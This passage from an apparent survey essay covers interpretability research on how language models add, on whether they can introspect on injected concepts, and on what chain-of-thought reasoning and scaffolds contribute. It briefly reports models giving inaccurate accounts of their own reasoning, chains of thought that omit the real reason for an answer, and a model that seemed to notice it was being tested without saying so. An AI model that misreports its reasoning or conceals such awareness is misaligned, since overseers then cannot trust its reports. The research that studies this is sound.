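where the sum is over a few whole numbers k, one for each circle. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 60 + 70 and c = 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For c = 18, the five cosines add up to about −2. A single circle with k = 1 would barely separate the two answers, because it would score them 1 and 0.998.

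The researchers found this pattern in the network's weights and in its neurons' activity. They also confirmed it by intervention, since removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, while removing every frequency except those five made them better.

They then measured how much of the mechanism was present at each stage of training. In one test, they kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network did on all pairs. In another, they removed those frequencies and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network mostly memorised. The trigonometric procedure then developed until about pass 9,400, while the network still did badly on new pairs. From then until about pass 14,000, the memorised answers faded and performance on new pairs improved sharply.

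At pass 9,000, the system would have failed to add new pairs, even though it already had most of a general procedure for doing so. This is the clearest case of researchers looking inside a model and finding a partial mechanism that a behavioural test would have missed. They could use these measures only because they already knew the finished procedure, and other networks may need different measures. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar small networks sometimes learn a different procedure for the same task.

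### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

A large language model has far too many weights for this kind of analysis. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces groups of neurons with features that people can often interpret. They then traced how these features influence one another, one prompt at a time.

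For 36 + 59, they found the two parallel paths described earlier, one for the approximate sum (about 92) and one for the last digit. The last-digit path uses features that respond to particular pairs of digits. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which indicates a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

If the model works this way, the estimate only has to be accurate enough to pick the right ten. A bad estimate would put the answer off by exactly 10, as would a missed carry in the general adder. The mistakes described in the previous section therefore wouldn't always distinguish the two methods. An answer of 105 would, because an estimate that was too high could produce it and a missed carry couldn't.

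The same last-digit feature was active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of references in which the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. The researchers checked such features by suppressing them or substituting others, and the output generally changed as expected. This is evidence that the model reuses part of a mechanism in different settings and hasn't just stored the answer to 36 + 59.

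When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They found no sign of that method in the computation that produced the sum. An interchange test for a "carry 1" state would therefore probably give a low score, though the model adds two-digit numbers well. (The next section discusses what such reports are worth.)

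The analysis has important gaps. The substitute for the whole model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. For individual prompts, the researchers added unexplained corrections to make the two match. The method also took the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

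### Larger models in 2026

Researchers still can't fully explain how any leading language model works, and some no longer make this their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how these produce behaviour. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

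One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Evaluators therefore have more need to examine models' internals, even though a complete account of them is still not possible.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in text and another to reconstruct the state from the description. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to register that it was being tested but didn't say so. Good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the state. But the description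 could still be false, because the training never rewarded truth directly, and the model may not have used the information. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a linear translation at each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably reveals intermediate results that the model uses in its reasoning, though they present this finding as informal and preliminary. For (a + b) + c, the lens could show a + b before the answer appears.

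Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern models have understandable jobs, so researchers can study them directly. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "neuron poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were judged interpretable. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his estimate depends on what counts as one job and how much of a neuron's weak activity is included.

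Even if the estimate is right, researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing which procedure it belongs to. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be part of the schoolbook method or of the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find out which, researchers would have to trace its connections and change its activity.

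## Do models that report on their own states have access to them?

Self-monitoring may be the easiest capability to imitate. People often write about what they are thinking and how they reached an answer, and language models learn from that writing. A model can therefore give a convincing account of its processing that is unrelated to what it actually did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. A model has access to an internal state only if information about that state reaches its report.

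### What access requires

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists three testable requirements for a model's report on its own state. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The influence must also stay inside the model, which rules out reports the model could have inferred from its own earlier output.

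Suppose the general adder also answers "Did you carry a 1?" Its answer could come from four sources, and all four would lead it to say yes after adding 36 and 59. The table shows three harder tests, whose correct answers are no, no and yes.

| Source of the adder's answer | 32 + 41 | 36 + 59, carry set to 0 | 36 + 59, asked before it prints the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The digits in the question | No | Yes | Yes |
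| The sum it has printed | No | No | No answer |
| The carry itself | No | No | Yes |

The third adder infers whether it carried from the answer it printed. Since 3 and 5 make 8, it must have carried if it printed 95. When the carry is set to 0, it prints 85 and correctly answers that it didn't carry. But anyone who saw the sum could have worked this out. Only the fourth adder has what philosophers call privileged access, a way of detecting its own state that observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without watching how they behave.

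Lindsey adds a fourth requirement, that the model must represent that it is in a state before reporting that state. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love" while it answers a question about its thoughts. The model might write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" had become the most likely next word. Lindsey says his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this requirement.

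### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. On those trials, he multiplied the bread pattern by a chosen strength and added it at one layer, from when he asked whether the model detected a thought until it finished answering. The prompt was the same with and without the injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

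Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 gave the most successes. With later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the word without first reporting an injection. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, but that is far below the 20 per cent success rate.

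Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. An injection might make the model say yes to any question, so he repeated the injections with unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. It didn't say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about a concept such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. He told the model it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections on 9 of 50 trials. Random patterns had to be injected more strongly to have any effect, and the model noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials.

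In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the bread pattern before the answer containing the word, the model more often said it had meant it and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect, so the model's reply evidently depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The injection worked best at a different layer than in the first experiment, which suggests that the two abilities have separate mechanisms.

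About a fifth of the time, these reports meet the three testable requirements for one kind of change, so they are evidence of a partial implementation. Nobody had trained the models to detect injections. Naming the word is weaker evidence than noticing the change, because the bread pattern makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. Lindsey also warns that other details in the reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishment.

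### Noticing a change without identifying it

The yes-or-no question can be misleading with smaller models. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a similar test. After they corrected for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the same injections pushed it just as far towards "yes" when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so it only appeared to be detecting them.

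They then injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was, so that a general tendency to say yes couldn't help. The same model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It could do this only when the researchers made the injections in the first few layers.

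Locating a change may not require much self-monitoring, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran a nine-sentence version on OLMo 3 32B. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, a simple probe found the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The architecture alone evidently carries some trace of the change forward.

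After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was 98.3 per cent accurate, but the model had not yet learned to report what the probe could read and was still guessing. By the end of its general training, before it was trained as an assistant, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. It therefore acquired the ability without training for the task, but the ability was narrow. The injected pattern was four times as large as the model's typical internal state, and accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers injected it at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

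Larger models often detect an injection but can't identify what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 words on two large open-weight models.

| Model | Reported an injection, best layer | Named the word, best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

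When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less if the injection was in later layers. Some of its correct answers therefore probably came from the injection continuing to push it towards the word as it answered.

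Their other controls leave some doubt about detection too. At one of the better settings, the injected Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and 16.3 per cent of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general willingness to agree probably explains only part of the effect. This is a partial implementation, in which the model has some access to whether its state was changed but little to the content of the change.

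In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model may retain more of the injected content than its answers show. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking the model about the concept. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. In some late layers, the model's state pointed almost entirely towards "yes", but the last few layers weakened this signal.

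With a different prompt, the researchers could often tell from a late layer which of nine concepts they had injected, identifying "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection may persist without being available to whatever produces the report. The explanatory document doesn't reliably help, since it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

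### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

A model that says it detects an injected thought may be responding to anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials where they injected nothing but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. The models had no other way to report that something was odd, so the researchers then offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

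Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, argue that detecting an anomaly can still be a form of introspective access if the anomaly is internal and causes the report. Singh and colleagues also require a state that represents something about another state. They point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a model's state became too large. The report would be accurate and would depend on the model's state, but it wouldn't involve self-monitoring in their sense.

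Under the three requirements above, such a rule counts as having access to one fact about the model. Using "access" this way is reasonable as long as nobody infers that the model can also report its plans or reasons. Warning of tampering requires more, because the models in this test couldn't distinguish tampering from a strange prompt.

The paper also criticizes a test that doesn't establish access at all. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences by how a model's internal state responded to them, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its own activity. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers which saw only the input words did as well or better. When they based the labels on an arbitrary feature of the model's state, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what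 it would get by always choosing the more common label. Like the adder that reads the digits in the question, the model could have succeeded on the original test without accessing its own state.

### How detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. By default, a group of "gate" features pushes the model to answer no. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, which each contribute a little to suppressing the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model has a working mechanism for noticing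 a change. Naming the concept depends largely on other, later parts of the model.

The ability seems to be a by-product of training for something else. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported a thought in about 40 per cent of cases, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, after training it to copy good answers had not been enough.

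Assistant training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a fixed pattern to add to the model's state, which raised detection of unfamiliar concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They infer that the pattern mostly amplifies a mechanism the model already has. But the main gate mattered less once the pattern was added, so training the pattern may have created part of the ability as well as revealing it.

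In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of injections involving new concepts and named the concept in 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms. Although this ability came from training, the researchers found that training had redirected an existing pathway rather than built a new one.

Zou and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The task was to identify which of ten positions in a text contained an injection, or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use anything it had already written. On average, the models identified the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, though only for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials.

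The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. "Gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, and "router heads" help select the position it names. They copied the gate heads' output from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' trial 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the position from the gate heads' trial 3 to 5 per cent. For this task too, a working mechanism that nobody trained into the models connects the internal change to the report.

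### Reports on ordinary states

Injections are artificial, and a user is more likely to ask a model about its ordinary processing. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open-weight models to judge sentences and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave those sentences. If a model had privileged access, its judgments should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's, but they didn't.

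*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a similar failure with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. A model judged the temperature of its own text no better than other models did. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge of high- and low-temperature text, so both results are closer to imitation than to access.

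There is better evidence that models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, so it was probably using information that the records didn't contain.

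Training brought out a working ability to predict features of the model's own answers, but this ability may not involve monitoring. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give could work out the answer and then read off the letter. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies even without special training. But doing well on one of the paper's tasks didn't guarantee doing well on another. Each kind of self-report therefore needs its own test before anyone relies on it, for example changing the state it describes and checking whether the report changes too.

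## Is reasoning that needs a written scratchpad the model's own?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1 only after it had given the sum, so its explanation couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads each step back as input, so the text can help produce it. Models can solve many problems this way that they can't solve when they have to answer immediately. Anyone who says such a model reasons has to decide whether the text is part of its thinking or outside help.

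### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps any two of them. The task is to read the list of swaps and give the final order.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| First and second places | B A C D E |
| Second and third places | B C A D E |
| First and fifth places | E C A D B |

The sequence of swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If the first two had happened the other way round, they would have left the cups in the order C A B D E.

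A person would update the row after each swap. A transformer, the type of network in most language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses only the results of the layer below. So in a single pass, a four-layer network can perform only about four steps that each depend on the one before. It could save steps by working in parallel, with one layer merging neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, the next merging pairs of those, and so on. This method takes ten rounds of merging for 1,024 swaps and eleven for 2,048, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

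Some tasks have a shortcut. To work out which way up a coin is after it has been turned over many times, a network only has to check whether the number of turns is odd. A few layers can do this for a list of turns of any length, if they store numbers precisely enough. Shortcuts also exist for up to four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

A model that writes down the row after every swap doesn't need a shortcut. Each written token starts a new pass through all the layers, and each pass only has to read the latest row and apply the next swap. Later passes can also use the internal states of earlier ones, but those results only move up through the layers, so only the written token can carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

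### How much each written step adds

Computer scientists describe the limits of a single pass with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). Earlier work found that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from this result and work out what else transformers can solve when they write intermediate steps before answering.

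| Written steps | For 1,000 input tokens, roughly | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Perhaps slightly more, though they found no problem on which this helps |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, including five cups |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets |
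| Any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a general argument that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine can also imitate t written steps in about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input, so writing doesn't let a transformer compute anything that an ordinary computer can't.

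Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, used a different method to prove a similar result, that with T written steps a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, the model can write down the value of one gate at each step. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One of these, modular addition, has a shortcut like the coin problem's, so networks with few layers can do it without a chain of thought. On the other three, which included combining rearrangements of five objects, networks with a chain needed only a few layers, while networks without one needed many layers or failed.

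These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting. They also concern what happens as inputs grow, so they don't rule out a particular model solving a particular problem without a scratchpad. For any single input length, a large enough circuit could be a lookup table, like the table adder.

### An assumption that nobody has proved

The claim that a single pass can't track five cups assumes that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹, which no one has proved. Circuits for problems in NC¹ can get deeper as the input grows, but only in proportion to log n, as in the merging method above. Tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits could solve it for lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

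Researchers widely believe that the classes differ, but apparently no one had proved it by late November 2026, despite the year's many AI-generated proofs in complexity theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a paper from that month, still assumes it. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed a new proof by Anthropic in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof separates two classes of algebraic computation, but Fortnow wrote that it gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

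A weaker version of the claim doesn't depend on whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. A transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits can't count accurately over very long inputs. Mathematicians have proved that the circuits corresponding to such a network can't solve even the coin problem for every length. The same kind of network can solve it by writing one step per turn of the coin, so writing adds power to at least one realistic kind of transformer.

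### What models can do without writing

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps a transformer can track in a single pass. They trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.7 per cent of the time. During training, they gave the networks without a written chain of thought the correct running result at every position. Even so, a two-layer network tracked only about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110.

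They also trained four-layer networks on two easier tasks with 60 possible answers. One is like adding up minutes on a clock. The other combines a part that needs only counting with one that needs a more complicated shortcut. The table shows the results for lists of 128 items.

| Task | Trained to write a chain | Same network, chain replaced | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 100% | About 1.7% | 100% |
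| Mixed task | 100% | About 1.7% | 25% |
| Five objects | 100% | About 1.7% | About 1.7% |

The middle column is the same for all three tasks, but for different reasons. A single pass can solve the clock task, as the last column shows, so the network in the first row depended on its chain only because it had learned to work that way. A single pass could in principle solve the mixed task, but training didn't produce a network that does so. The five-object task is the only one for which theory suggests that no network of fixed depth could handle lists of every length in a single pass. Replacing a model's chain therefore shows that this model relies on writing, but not that the task requires it.

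Larger models also do much worse without their chains of thought. He et al. let four open-weight reasoning models finish their chains on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 per cent. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, retained the most accuracy, but it lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder high-school competition.

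These figures probably underestimate what the models can do without a scratchpad, because developers trained them to reason in writing before answering. A model trained to answer at once might do better, as the small networks did on the clock task. The models were also fairly small. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

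Theory doesn't explain every failure either. When the researchers described the five-object task to Qwen3 models in words, no model scored above 3 per cent without its chain of thought, even for lists of four rearrangements. But the models did equally badly on the clock task, which a single pass can solve, so they evidently hadn't learned to do either task without writing out the steps.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, can reproduce some of the gains from a chain of thought. They explain that filler gives the network more positions to work with, but no extra steps in sequence. If the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 100, each extra position could check a different pair. Extra positions are little use for the five cups, because each row depends on the one before.

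### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought can read like a derivation even if the answer came from somewhere else. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is cited by He and colleagues as evidence that chains often omit the true reasons for an answer. A model might, for example, take its answer from a hint in the question and then write a calculation that never mentions the hint.

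How much this matters depends on the difficulty of the problem. If a model can solve a problem in one pass, it may already have the answer before it writes anything, and the chain may be decoration. If one pass isn't enough, the chain has to carry some of the work. He and colleagues make this exact with what they call the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth can achieve on it. They prove that if someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content,

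loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling.

Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of the problems in some task and the ceiling is 20 per cent. Replacing its chains with dots must lower its score by at least 70 percentage points, however its developers trained it. A companion theorem implies that no process of fixed depth could have written similar chains, so the steps must build on one another.

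The theorems hold even if the chain is misleading or unreadable. A model could write the order of the cups in a private code, or track the cups correctly while giving a false reason for doing the task. Chen and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the theorems, because a chain can be necessary for an answer and still leave out why the model gave it.

Nobody knows the limit on what a model can solve in maths competitions without a written scratchpad, so researchers have to rely on experiments. In one experiment, He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's chains of thought short on the 2024 AIME and made it answer.

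| Share of chain kept | Correct answers | Chains that already stated the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model rarely did better than someone who copied the answer from the text, so it seems to have reached most answers while writing rather than before it started. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by no more than 4.5 percentage points, but the answer was already in one of those sentences and the model only had to find it. This experiment shows how the model reads a finished chain, and the order may still have been essential when the model was writing it.

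A better test is to change a written step while the model is still working. If someone changed B C A D E to C B A D E halfway through a list of swaps, a model that used its written rows would continue from the changed row and get the final order wrong. A model that tracked the cups internally would ignore or correct the change. This is the written equivalent of setting the general adder's carry to 0.

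### A memory that can run any program

Schuurmans (2023) showed that a fixed language model can run any program if it has an external memory it can read from and write to. A Turing machine does this by looking up simple rules of the form "in this state, if you read this symbol, write that one and move left", and a few dozen rules are enough to run any program stored in its memory. The model only has to apply the right rule each time, so the result doesn't show that the model itself has every capability a computer could have.

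If the memory contains a chess program, the whole system can play chess. The model deserves credit for following instructions accurately, but the knowledge of chess came from whoever wrote the program. Turing's reply to Lovelace about programmable machines raised the same difficulty. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted ideas from this work to show that a transformer doesn't need a separate memory, because its own text can serve as one. The model then provides its own storage, but the procedure may still have come from elsewhere. A model that works out for itself to write down the row of cups after each swap has done more than one whose prompt tells it to.

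Running a long program also requires great accuracy. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tests models on long lists of updates to variables in a computer program. The hardest updates swap two variables, as the cups swap places. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when the updates only gave variables new values, but on the hardest problems their scores fell almost to zero as the lists grew longer.

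External software can do more than store text. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) analyses a scaffold that searches for a route on a map of one-way streets. The model only answers whether a street leads directly from one place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far and determines the next question. Together they can always find out whether a route exists. If the complexity class NL isn't contained in TC⁰, as is widely believed, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this alone for maps of every size in one pass, or even with about log n written steps for a map of size n.

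The researchers also tested whether a model could learn to do what a scaffold does. They put small models inside search programs for bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, then trained models of the same size on records of the searches. The trained models performed much worse than the scaffolded originals, even after more training on more records. Larger models trained on the records caught up and eventually did better. On a separate arithmetic task, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap.

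They found something similar with competition maths. A scaffold that called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times and combined its attempts reached 43.6 per cent, while the same model, trained to write out the whole process in one continuous text, levelled off at about 36 per cent. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. So the scaffold contributed something that the smaller model couldn't take over, at least with this training. In the route example, the scaffold's contribution was to conduct the search, while the model read the map. If a model kept the list of places in its own chain of thought and chose where to look next, the search would be its own.

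### Working memory or outside support?

On one reading, a chain of thought is the model's working memory. The model produces and interprets every step, and the software only picks each token and passes it back. This loop would be useless with a random model, so the model must be doing the reasoning. The guessing scaffold described earlier, by contrast, succeeded even with a random model because its checker did the arithmetic.

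Recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each token to the next, support this reading. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that one such design, a version of Gated DeltaNet, can in theory track any system with a fixed number of states, including the five cups, without writing anything. Most people would say this network keeps track of the cups itself. A transformer that writes B C A D E and reads it back stores the same information for the same purpose. The writing is therefore part of the transformer's reasoning too, under the parity principle that Clark and Chalmers applied to Otto's notebook.

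On the other reading, the text is an outside support that the model was trained to use. Anyone with access to it can read, edit or delete it between steps, which is much harder to do with a thought. Each token also carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries fewer than 17 bits, while the model's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. Seventeen bits are more than enough to record the order of five cups, but may be too few for a complicated, half-finished idea. A model can also come to depend on writing for something that a similar network does without it, as the clock task showed.

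People who do sums with pencil and paper are in a similar position, and we usually credit them with the result because they still carry the digits themselves. We would give less credit to someone who copied the working from a friend or followed a worksheet that spelled out every step.

The comparison fails when we take the paper away. A person can still work through a sum step by step in her head, and may fail only because she loses track of the digits. A transformer that has to answer at once loses the steps as well as the storage. It is more like a person who must answer the moment she hears the question, and failing under that rule is poor evidence that she can't reason. So it is misleading to treat a model's score without a written chain of reasoning as its true ability and any improvement with one as help.

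The first reading is therefore better when the model writes all the steps itself and nothing else selects or corrects them, because the reasoning then belongs to the model running over many passes, even though no single pass could do it. Harding and Sharadin's narrow definition of a model covers only a single pass, so it treats the repeated passes as background conditions. That definition is reasonable for testing, but it doesn't give anything else a better claim to the reasoning, because the model, not the loop around it, works out where each cup goes.

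## What changes when a scaffold is removed or exchanged?

A model that writes out its reasoning needs software only to pass the text back to it, but most scaffolds do much more. The obvious way to find out how much a scaffold contributes is to remove or replace it and compare the scores.

No test removes the scaffold entirely, though. A model can't play a game unless some software shows it the board and carries out its moves, so a score "without a scaffold" is a score with a very simple one.

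### Games without instructions

The best-documented case is the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn, the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes a move. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

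The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. A scaffold can therefore raise the score by saving moves, even in games that the model would have finished anyway.

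When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize had already worked with researchers who built scaffolds for three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to look up what it needed in the record of its earlier moves. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this scaffold and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the scaffold.

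The two results show that the same scaffold can be decisive in one unfamiliar game and useless in another. ARC Prize took them as clear evidence that such scaffolds don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games either, and according to the paper, the researchers had no access to the other public games when they built the scaffold. To score 97.1 per cent, Opus 4.6 must also have been able to read the board and enter moves correctly.

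A scaffold can also contain the solutions. ARC Prize released one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying winning moves recorded from people, much as a table adder looks up stored sums. ARC Prize therefore bases its official results on games it keeps hidden.

### Letting a model keep its reasoning

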